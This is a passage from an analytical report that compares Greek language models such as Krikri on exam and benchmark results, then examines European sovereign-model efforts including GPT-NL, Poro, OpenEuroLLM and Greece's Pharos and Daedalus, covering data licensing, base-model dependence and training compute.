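*Evaluating Monolingual and Multilingual Large Language Models for Greek Question Answering* (Mastrokostas, Giarelis and Karacapilidis, 2026), from the University of Patras, tested 11 models on six Greek datasets. The researchers built one of these, DemosQA, from 600 questions on Reddit's r/greece forum. Each question comes with four user replies, and the model has to pick the one with the most upvotes.

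With the simplest prompt, Krikri and GPT-4o mini tied on DemosQA at 57.2%. Averaged over three prompts, Krikri led 56.5% to 55.6%, a difference of about six questions. This is a good result for a small open model, but the test measures agreement with Reddit users, who may upvote a reply for reasons other than accuracy. On the medical, civil-service and educational exams, GPT-4o mini led by 22, 12 and 14 points, respectively.

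Krikri beat EuroLLM 9B on all six datasets, averaging 57.8% to EuroLLM's 46.2%. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 45.0%. Krikri's lead over EuroLLM is much wider here than any in GreekMMLU, and the most likely explanation is the difference in method. For GreekMMLU, Zhang and colleagues counted the option an open-weight model gave the highest probability as its answer. In Patras, the model had to write a reply, and a program then tried to extract the answer from it. A model that is bad at following instructions loses marks this way even on questions it could otherwise get right, and EuroLLM had already done much worse than Krikri on IFEval.

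Other details of the method also affect the scores. The Patras team compressed the open models to 4 bits per parameter to fit them on an inexpensive graphics card, which may have hurt some models more than others. Adding a sentence that assigned the model a role raised Krikri's score on one dataset, Greek TruthfulQA, from 37.8% to 54.0%. Teuken averaged 23.6% on DemosQA, below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the test setup failed for Teuken, so the score is poor evidence about its Greek.

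ILSP should worry that Gemma 2 9B, which was not adapted to Greek, averaged 60.1% over the six datasets, more than Krikri. A Greek team choosing a base model in mid-2024 might have done better to start from Gemma 2, as a Bulgarian team did when it built BgGPT from the 27-billion-parameter version.

### School exams

In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis tested Krikri on the Panhellenic exams, which decide university entrance in Greece, and on entrance exams for selective state schools. All three work at ILSP, and Prokopidis helped build Krikri. They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B and two larger general models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 32B. The scores below are percentages for the university-entrance questions.

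| Question type | Krikri 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (multiple choice, true or false) | 56.7 | 49.5 | 72.5 | 66.1 |
| Short fixed answers | 15.6 | 11.9 | 28.7 | 23.9 |
| Open answers | 59.3 | 30.8 | 74.0 | 75.5 |

Krikri again beat Llama and lost to the larger Qwen3 and Gemma 4 overall, but it outscored both larger models on closed questions in two of the ten subjects, history and Greek language. In history it scored 63.3%, against 53.3% for Qwen3 and 50.0% for Gemma 4, and it also led narrowly on the open history questions. In Greek language it scored 96.7%, against 86.7% for each of the larger models. Kyriazi and colleagues take the Greek language result as proof that language training can make up for smaller size.

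Each of these two subjects has only 30 closed questions. In history, Krikri got 19 right, Qwen3 16 and Gemma 4 15. In Greek language, Krikri got 29 right and the larger models 26 each. If two equally good models made five mistakes between them on such an exam, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as one and four about 35% of the time. The selective-school exams provide far better evidence, with 735 closed questions on Greek language, and their results go against the paper's conclusion: Krikri scored 56.5%, Qwen3 68.3% and Gemma 4 75.9%. In written answers about Greek, Krikri ties with Gemma 4 on the university exam and leads it by 1.6 points on the school one, but these involve only 42 and 61 questions.

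Small tests have misled ILSP before. Roussis and colleagues had Krikri translate 100 sentences of Ancient Greek into Modern Greek and reported a BLEU score of 54.7. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Ancient Greek to Modern Greek Machine Translation* (Mavromatis, Sofianopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of only 8.3 for the same task on 2,000 passages. Further training on more than 128,000 translated pairs raised this only to 13.2. Freer human translations would lower the score even if Krikri translated equally well, but the gap is sixfold, so the first figure is nearly useless as a guide to how well Krikri handles Ancient Greek.

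Krikri's large lead over Llama on open answers, 59.3% to 30.8%, should also be discounted somewhat. Gemma 3 27B marked these answers, and Krikri learned much of its answering style from Gemma 2. If judges favour models trained on their own output, they may also favour models trained on output from the same family. Gemma 3 also marked leniently, giving a quarter of the marks to an answer that misidentified what a pronoun referred to. On closed questions, which need no judge, Krikri led Llama by 7 points, compared with 28 on open ones.

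Memorised exam papers probably do not explain these results. Kyriazi and colleagues held back the 2026 university-entrance questions, which appeared after Krikri's release. On the 68 closed questions, the models kept the same order, with Gemma 4 scoring 80.9%, Krikri 72.1% and Llama 57.4%.

### Krikri's English

ILSP says that its training also improved Llama's English, since the base model's average rose by 0.8 points. The results for the chat version, which most people would use, are evidence against this. On six English tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, Krikri averaged 24.2% and Llama 23.8%. But Krikri scored 11.6 points higher than Llama on one of these tests, IFEval, and averaged about 1.8 points lower on the other five.

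| English test | Llama 3.1 8B chat | Krikri 8B chat |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 49.2 | 60.8 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 15.6 | 11.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| MuSR (reasoning over long stories) | 8.6 | 10.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 31.1 | 25.7 |

Without IFEval, Krikri's average is 16.9% and Llama's is 18.7%. Krikri scored about a quarter lower than Llama in mathematics and a sixth lower in academic knowledge. Roussis and colleagues describe the academic knowledge score as "slightly below" Llama's, which understates the gap.

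Much of Krikri's loss in English may come from chat training, where Meta's effort was far larger than ILSP's, rather than from Greek pretraining. Before chat training, Krikri's base version was only 1.1 points below Llama's on the ordinary MMLU, which is easier than MMLU-Pro. Someone who wants a chat model for Greek conversation loses little by choosing Krikri, but Llama is the better choice for English mathematics.

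### Is size now the main limit?

Moving from the 8-billion-parameter to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 raises the GreekMMLU score by nearly 20 points, while adapting the smaller version to Greek raises it by 7. Increasing model size therefore looks like the obvious way to improve results, and KIEFER, a Greek company, has tried it with models more than three times as large as Krikri.

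The first was Sophea K1, a 28-billion-parameter model that KIEFER announced in April 2026. Proto Thema's *KIEFER AI Open Hackathon 2026* (2026) calls it Greece's first open-source large language model, although Meltemi came out two years earlier. KIEFER reports that it scored 83.3% on GreekMMLU, higher than any open-weight model in the original study but well below Gemini 3 Flash.

Sophea-Titan-1, with 27 billion parameters, followed in July. It is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, according to KIEFER's *Sophea Titan 1 FP8*. BusinessNews.gr's *KIEFER* (2026) describes it as a text-and-image model, adapted to Greek by supervised training, for organisations that want to run it on their own machines. KIEFER recommends switching off its reasoning mode to get the best Greek.

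The launch article gives no test scores, but KIEFER's later *Sophea Genesis 1* reports results on KIEFER's own test of Greek inflection, the changing endings of nouns, adjectives and verbs. Titan-1 produces the correct forms for 71.4% of items, compared with 63.0% for the Qwen model it is built on. Gemma 4 31B scores 52.6% and the older Qwen3 32B scores 35.0%. Genesis-1, a newer KIEFER model with 27 billion parameters, reaches 84.0%. The ranking needs an outside check because KIEFER both wrote the test and trained the top-scoring model. But the scores range from 35% to 84% among models of about the same size, so more parameters alone do not ensure correct Greek grammar.

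Model size doesn't fully explain exam results. Gemma 3 12B beat both EuroLLM-22B and Qwen2.5 32B on GreekMMLU, so a better base model can help as much as a bigger one. Krikri's size limits its performance, and the age of its base model, which dates from 2024, seems to as well.

Adaptation also adds less when the base model is stronger, as with the larger Poro 2 in Finnish. In KIEFER's *Sophea OSS v1*, Greek fine-tuning lowered average Greek scores by 3.2 points and GreekMMLU from 66.3% to 61.3%, while English scores rose by a point. KIEFER attributes the loss to answers in the wrong format rather than forgotten knowledge. A larger Krikri would very likely be a better model, but its lead over its base model would probably be smaller.

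### Comparing countries

Krikri and the small Poro 2 both started from Llama 3.1 8B, and their developers report the same average gain, 10.8 points. The two averages come from different sets of tests, so the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that adaptation works equally well in Greek and Finnish. Italian and Dutch developers use still other tests, so a higher percentage in one country doesn't mean that its model is better.

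Belebele is the closest thing to a common test, with the same reading passages and questions in 122 languages. Comparing raw scores would still be unfair, because Llama may have started with better Finnish than Greek. Comparing each model's gain over the same unadapted Llama would be fairer. The results above compare EuroLLM and Teuken with Krikri only in Greek, and they leave out Poro 2 and Minerva. They also include no large model trained from scratch mainly on Greek, so Katsouros's claim that adapting an existing model works better remains untested.

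### Safety

ILSP added safety examples to Krikri's chat training and reviewed responses by hand, but it did not systematically test the model for discrimination, hate speech, dangerous information or misinformation. Roussis and colleagues say this was because there was too little suitable test material in Greek. They also warn that Krikri is more likely than larger models to make things up.

The newer Greek benchmarks do not fill this gap, since they mostly test knowledge. The closest to a safety test is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. On the Greek translation, Krikri's base version scored 54.2% and Llama's scored 51.1%, Krikri's smallest gain over Llama on any of ILSP's six Greek tests. A ministry or hospital that wanted to offer Krikri to the public would have to write most of the safety tests itself.

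## Data rights, foreign base models and shared European resources

Besides test scores, a ministry or hospital choosing a model may need to know what text the model was trained on and be sure that nobody can withdraw it. European projects call a model under national or European control "sovereign", but they differ on what has to be controlled. The Dutch GPT-NL project wants control of everything from the training text to the organisation that owns the model. ILSP's Greek models give users less control, limited to a copy of the parameters and the freedom to run it on their own machines.

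### GPT-NL: a Dutch model trained on permitted text

The Dutch applied research organisation TNO is building GPT-NL with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes. The economics ministry pledged €13.5 million for GPT-NL, according to TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023).

TNO's project page, *GPT-NL*, explains that the team trained the model from scratch because an adapted model can inherit text of unknown origin, copyright problems and personal data from its base model. The team trained GPT-NL only on public-domain and openly licensed works, public-sector text, synthetic text and copyrighted material whose owners agreed. It used nothing from Wikipedia or general web crawls.

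The best-known part of GPT-NL's data is news. In July 2025, Dutch commercial publishers agreed through their trade association, NDP Nieuwsmedia, to supply archives from more than 30 titles. The news agency ANP joined them. According to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), this adds over 20 billion tokens and should double the amount of high-quality Dutch text. That implies roughly 40 billion tokens of such text, or about 7% of the corpus. Most of GPT-NL's training data must therefore be English, program code and other Dutch text. Krikri's corpus has 56.7 billion tokens of Greek, though ILSP counts tokens differently and took much of its Greek from the web.

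Professional users of GPT-NL will pay a licence fee, and part of it will go to the data suppliers, according to IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026). Suppliers can also join a Content Board and have a say in the model's future. The team originally meant to let them leave at any time, but it could not retrain the model for every departure. A publisher can still stop supplying text, but the articles it has already supplied stay in the current model. Under a compromise described in TNO's progress report, *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), either the team takes measures to keep the departing supplier's text out of the model's answers, or the supplier keeps receiving payment until a new version comes out.

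The team also removed email addresses and phone numbers, built filters for information about public figures, and published an assessment of the privacy risks. Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026) reports that France's privacy regulator adjusted its guidance in light of the project's experience.

GPT-NL has 26 billion parameters and follows the design of Llama 3, but uses none of Meta's trained parameters. The team trained it on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer, from June to December 2025. IO+ describes a dataset of nearly two trillion tokens, but TNO's project slides, *GPT-NL*, list about 540 billion, which the model went through three times. The slides also list a context window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, which is short for a model meant to summarise documents and answer questions from retrieved text.

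For chat training, one person wrote each instruction and another wrote the answer. This had produced about 10,000 of a planned 15,000 examples by the time of the slides. These examples came to 3 million tokens, less than 2% of the text TNO lists for fine-tuning.

### The beta and the pilots

TNO gave a beta version to selected organisations in February 2026. The interior ministry pays for three of the first five pilots:

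- Gem, a chatbot used by nearly 30 municipalities, is trying GPT-NL for answering residents' questions.
- HIP, an assistant that helps civil servants write clear letters, is comparing it with the best model HIP uses now.
- A planned assistant for the government website Overheid.nl is comparing it with a commercial model.

The Netherlands Forensic Institute is fine-tuning GPT-NL to classify forensic evidence, and the research organisation TNO is trying it on work too sensitive for Microsoft's Copilot. The five users are the project's own partners and a ministry. None comes from the open market, as Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) points out, so they are weak evidence of demand.

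The GPT-NL team hoped to have ten participants by spring. In late June, CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026) listed four organisations running studies: the interior ministry, TNO, the NFI and the Dutch national library, which was the latest to join. The library planned to test until mid-November whether GPT-NL could help readers search newspapers, books and magazines more than 140 years old. DPG Media, a large newspaper publisher, is now testing the model in its newsroom.

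CENL expected a public version of GPT-NL at the end of 2026, but by late November TNO had not announced one on the project's page. Even after release, users will have to request the parameters and accept a licence. TNO wants to know who has the model so that it can tell them about changes, for example when a supplier withdraws its data. This makes GPT-NL less open than Krikri, which anyone can download.

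### Is GPT-NL good enough?

Edwin Rijgersberg, the NFI's project leader for GPT-NL until September 2025, used test results from a TNO technical document to compare GPT-NL with GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2. At least two of the three beat GPT-NL on each of four Dutch tests, although their developers had not targeted Dutch. GPT-NL scored barely above random guessing on factual knowledge.

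In the Kluwer Copyright Blog essay *GPT-NL respects copyright*, Keller (2026) blames GPT-NL's test results on the project's rule for training data. EU law lets developers train on text they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. GPT-NL's team asks for permission first, which excludes most of the text it could legally have used. Keller therefore compares GPT-NL with Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers used the open web but removed text from owners who had opted out. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus beat GPT-NL on all four tests. On factual knowledge, Apertus scored 41.46 on a scale where guessing gives about 0 and a perfect score is 100.

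Keller acknowledges that this is not a controlled experiment. Apertus had more text and a different mix of it, and GPT-NL's scores date from before its chat training. But the permission rule is much of the reason GPT-NL had less text and a narrower range of it, so Keller's explanation is probably at least partly right.

TNO does not claim that GPT-NL matches the leading models. Saskia Lensink, GPT-NL's product manager, told an audience in April that the aim was to perform roughly as well as earlier, widely used models, which is enough for summarising and for answering questions from supplied documents. Weak factual knowledge matters less if the facts are in the document. However, one of the tests GPT-NL lost to Apertus was reading comprehension, where the answer is in the passage. TNO also reports that GPT-NL summarises better than GPT-3, while Keller puts its summarising score at the bottom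 of the scale. Both could be true if chat training fixed the problem, and published scores for the beta would show whether it did.

*Dutch Needs Its Own AI Models* (van der Meulen, 2026) describes a presentation in which Lensink and a Flemish colleague showed that most language models already handle Dutch quite well. The argument for GPT-NL therefore can't rest on a lack of models that write Dutch. Van der Meulen complains that these models know Dutch and Flemish culture less well and lean towards an English-speaking view of the world. That is a reason to train on Dutch newspapers and archives, though the four tests provide little evidence of whether it worked.

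The other doubt is about funding. The €13.5 million covered a first version and a team of about 25. Lokke Moerel, a law professor who advised the project, says the Netherlands is better at starting experiments than at investing in what follows. The publishers also have a stake, because they will share little revenue if few organisations buy a licence.

### What the Greek models inherit

ILSP knows what text it added to its models but little about the text Mistral AI and Meta used to train the base models. It therefore cannot check that earlier text for personal information or tell a Greek author whether it includes a particular book. Choosing its own Greek text carefully does not solve these problems.

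The base model also limits the licence. Meltemi uses Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model with few conditions. Krikri uses Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, which allows most commercial use but requires products to display "Built with Llama" and users to follow Meta's acceptable-use rules. ILSP's description of Krikri's licence as "permissive open-source" is too generous, because open-source licences do not restrict what people may use software for. Meta set these terms, although they would rarely cause problems for a Greek ministry. ILSP's switch from Mistral to Llama improved its Greek scores but gave up some legal freedom.

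ILSP also credits Amazon's cloud for both models, so even the training it did itself relied on an American company.

The argument for adapting a foreign base model is that it was affordable and that Greek organisations can run the result themselves, without sending their data abroad. At the usual 2 bytes per parameter, Krikri takes up about 16 GB and fits on one good graphics card, while GPT-NL would need about 52 GB.

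Being able to run Krikri locally matters a lot, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. Shortly before Keller's essay appeared, Anthropic's Fable model abruptly became unavailable, setting off a Dutch debate about dependence on American AI. ILSP still depends on others for its next base model, because it cannot make Meta or anyone else release a better one on terms it can accept.

### How much computing each approach takes

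Krikri trained on 16 processors for about 50 days, or 16 × 50 × 24 = 19,200 processor-hours. GPT-NL trained on 88 processors for three passes through the data, each taking about a month and a half. That is about 137 days in total, or 88 × 137 × 24 ≈ 290,000 processor-hours. The other figures below are calculated from the training runs already described.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Processors | Processor-hours |
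|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltemi | 7 billion | 112 billion | 8 Nvidia H100 | 3,300 |
| Krikri | 8 billion | 110 billion | 16 Nvidia H200 | 19,200 |
| GPT-NL | 26 billion | 1.6 trillion | 88 Nvidia H100 | 290,000 |
| Poro 34B | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 512 AMD | 811,000 |
| Teuken | 7 billion | 6 trillion | JUWELS supercomputer | 812,000 |

GPT-NL took about 15 times as many processor-hours as Krikri, but this is only a rough comparison because the chips differ. The H200 calculates at about the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory. Poro and Teuken used older, slower chips.

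Another comparison uses the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is usually about 6 × parameters × tokens. That gives 2.5 × 10²³ operations for GPT-NL and 5.3 × 10²¹ for Krikri, a ratio of 48. Krikri's training evidently completed fewer of these operations per hour, perhaps because it used much longer passages, which add work that the formula leaves out.

Adapting an existing model costs a team far less than training one from scratch, but only because someone else has paid for the base model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 136 times as many tokens as ILSP added to adapt it.

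### Silo AI and the meaning of "sovereign"

The Finnish company Silo AI and a Finnish university trained Poro 34B from scratch on a public European supercomputer, so it looked like a sovereign model by almost any definition. Then, in 2024, the American chipmaker AMD bought Silo AI for about $665 million.

Poro 34B is still available under its Apache 2.0 licence after the sale. The University of Turku is still public, and European institutions still own the LUMI supercomputer. But the sale transferred the company's engineers and their expertise to an American group. The next Finnish model, Poro 2, was adapted from Meta's Llama.

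An open licence therefore protects an existing model, but ownership affects who can make the next one. Lensink says people ask whether GPT-NL will end up as an American company, and answers that TNO never will. Public ownership is an advantage here as long as public funding continues. However, no project in the table controls its supply of chips, which come from the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

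### Shared computers

European projects compete less than their national labels suggest. They use the same machines and often the same data, and many institutes belong to several consortia.

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) brings together the EU, more than 30 countries and private associations to buy supercomputers. Researchers apply for time on them. LUMI, in northern Finland, cost more than €200 million, about half of it from the EU and the rest from Finland and partner countries. Researchers in non-partner countries such as Greece can apply for the EU's share of the machine. The Poro, Viking and EuroLLM teams trained their models on EuroHPC machines, and ILSP did the same for Krikri's speech version.

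Shared European computing gives a small country access to a computer it could not afford, but for a limited time and on someone else's schedule. ILSP faced similar pressure with the processors it rented from Amazon, but European public bodies decide who gets time on the shared machines.

### Shared data

HPLT (High Performance Language Technologies) is an EU-funded project that turns web archives into training text. Charles University in Prague leads it, and its members include the universities of Edinburgh, Helsinki, Oslo and Turku. The second version of its collection holds about 8 trillion tokens in 193 languages. ILSP is not a member, but HPLT publishes the collection for anyone to use. The shared collection saves each national team from cleaning the same web pages, but it gave the weakest results of the three collections in the Finnish trials.

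GPT-NL's team would not use text like this, because its owners have not given permission. The Common European Language Data Space suits licensed material better. In this federated system, organisations keep their text on their own machines and exchange it through shared software called a connector, which works alongside a system that checks who may have access. The EU funds the data space through its Digital Europe programme. ILSP is the lead technical partner, responsible for designing and deploying the whole infrastructure. The project released a beta of version 2.0 of the software in 2025.

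A publisher could use the data space to license its archive to several projects without handing it to a central collection. That might spare the next country the years GPT-NL's team spent on negotiations, but the money to pay publishers would still have to come from elsewhere.

### Joint work on models

The Alliance for Language Technologies (ALT-EDIC) is a European consortium whose members are countries. It was founded in 2024 and is based in France. ILSP has represented Greece from the start, working with the country's digital ministry, and is a core partner in two of the consortium's projects.

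LLMs4EU helps organisations fine-tune European multilingual models. ILSP supplies Greek data, develops and tests models, and leads the work on language data and the infrastructure for sharing it. The other project, ALT-EDIC4EU, is setting up a European centre for evaluating language technology and organising a survey of existing models. The centre could be especially useful because each country still reports results on its own tests.

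OpenEuroLLM is building new base models. It began in 2025 with 20 organisations and a budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU provides €20.6 million. Charles University leads the project. Silo AI, by then part of AMD, initially co-led it, so an American-owned company helped run one of Europe's main projects for technological independence. The members include SURF and ALT-EDIC. Greece is connected to the project through ALT-EDIC, although ILSP is not a member.

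The project has now released Prelude 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026) reported on 4 December that the release includes the parameters, training code, logs and much of the training data. This could solve part of ILSP's problem, because a Greek team that adapted Prelude could inspect much of the data its base model was trained on, which it cannot do with Llama. The resulting Greek model may not be better, however, since strong English mattered most in a base model in the Finnish experiments.

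### Pharos, Daedalus and ILSP's next model

Greece is also building its own computing capacity. Pharos is one of the first seven AI Factories, EuroHPC centres that give companies, researchers and public bodies computing time, data and expert help. EuroHPC and the Greek digital ministry share the cost. Pharos covers health, sustainability, and language and culture. ILSP leads the language and culture work, which includes developing Greek language models. A state-owned company runs the business side. Greece's Growthfund owns 70% of the company and the ministry owns 30%.

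ILSP is preparing a new model under Pharos, according to Euro2day's *Τα 35 χρόνια του ΙΕΛ και η επόμενη ημέρα στην έρευνα* (2026). E-Radio.gr's *Η ελληνική ΑΙ που φιλοδοξεί να μάθει αργκό* (2026) reports that Pharos is laying the groundwork for Greek models and does not offer a finished chatbot.

Pharos will use Daedalus, a supercomputer in a former power station at Lavrio, south-east of Athens. EuroHPC JU (2026) announced the supercomputer's inauguration on 19 October and reported that it had ranked 31st in the world in June. According to EconoTimes' *Greece Inaugurates Daedalus Supercomputer, Plans December Access* (2026), the budget is €58.9 million, including €41 million for equipment and related work from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Daedalus uses Nvidia processors.

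Daedalus has completed the ranking test, but its switch-on in October was symbolic. The operator, GRNET, still had to finish configuring it, and the ministry expected to admit users gradually from December 2026. At the inauguration, GRNET had not yet announced the terms or deadlines for applying.

Once open, Daedalus should be large enough for much more than adapting another existing model. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia processors of the same type and recorded 1,000 petaflops in the June ranking. Daedalus recorded 85.69, which suggests that it has about 2,000 processors. At that size, GPT-NL's 290,000 processor-hours would take about six days on the whole machine, or two months on a tenth of it. ILSP would then have enough computing power to train a Greek model from scratch, but it would still need enough good text. GPT-NL's experience suggests that this text will be harder to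 get if every owner has to agree first.
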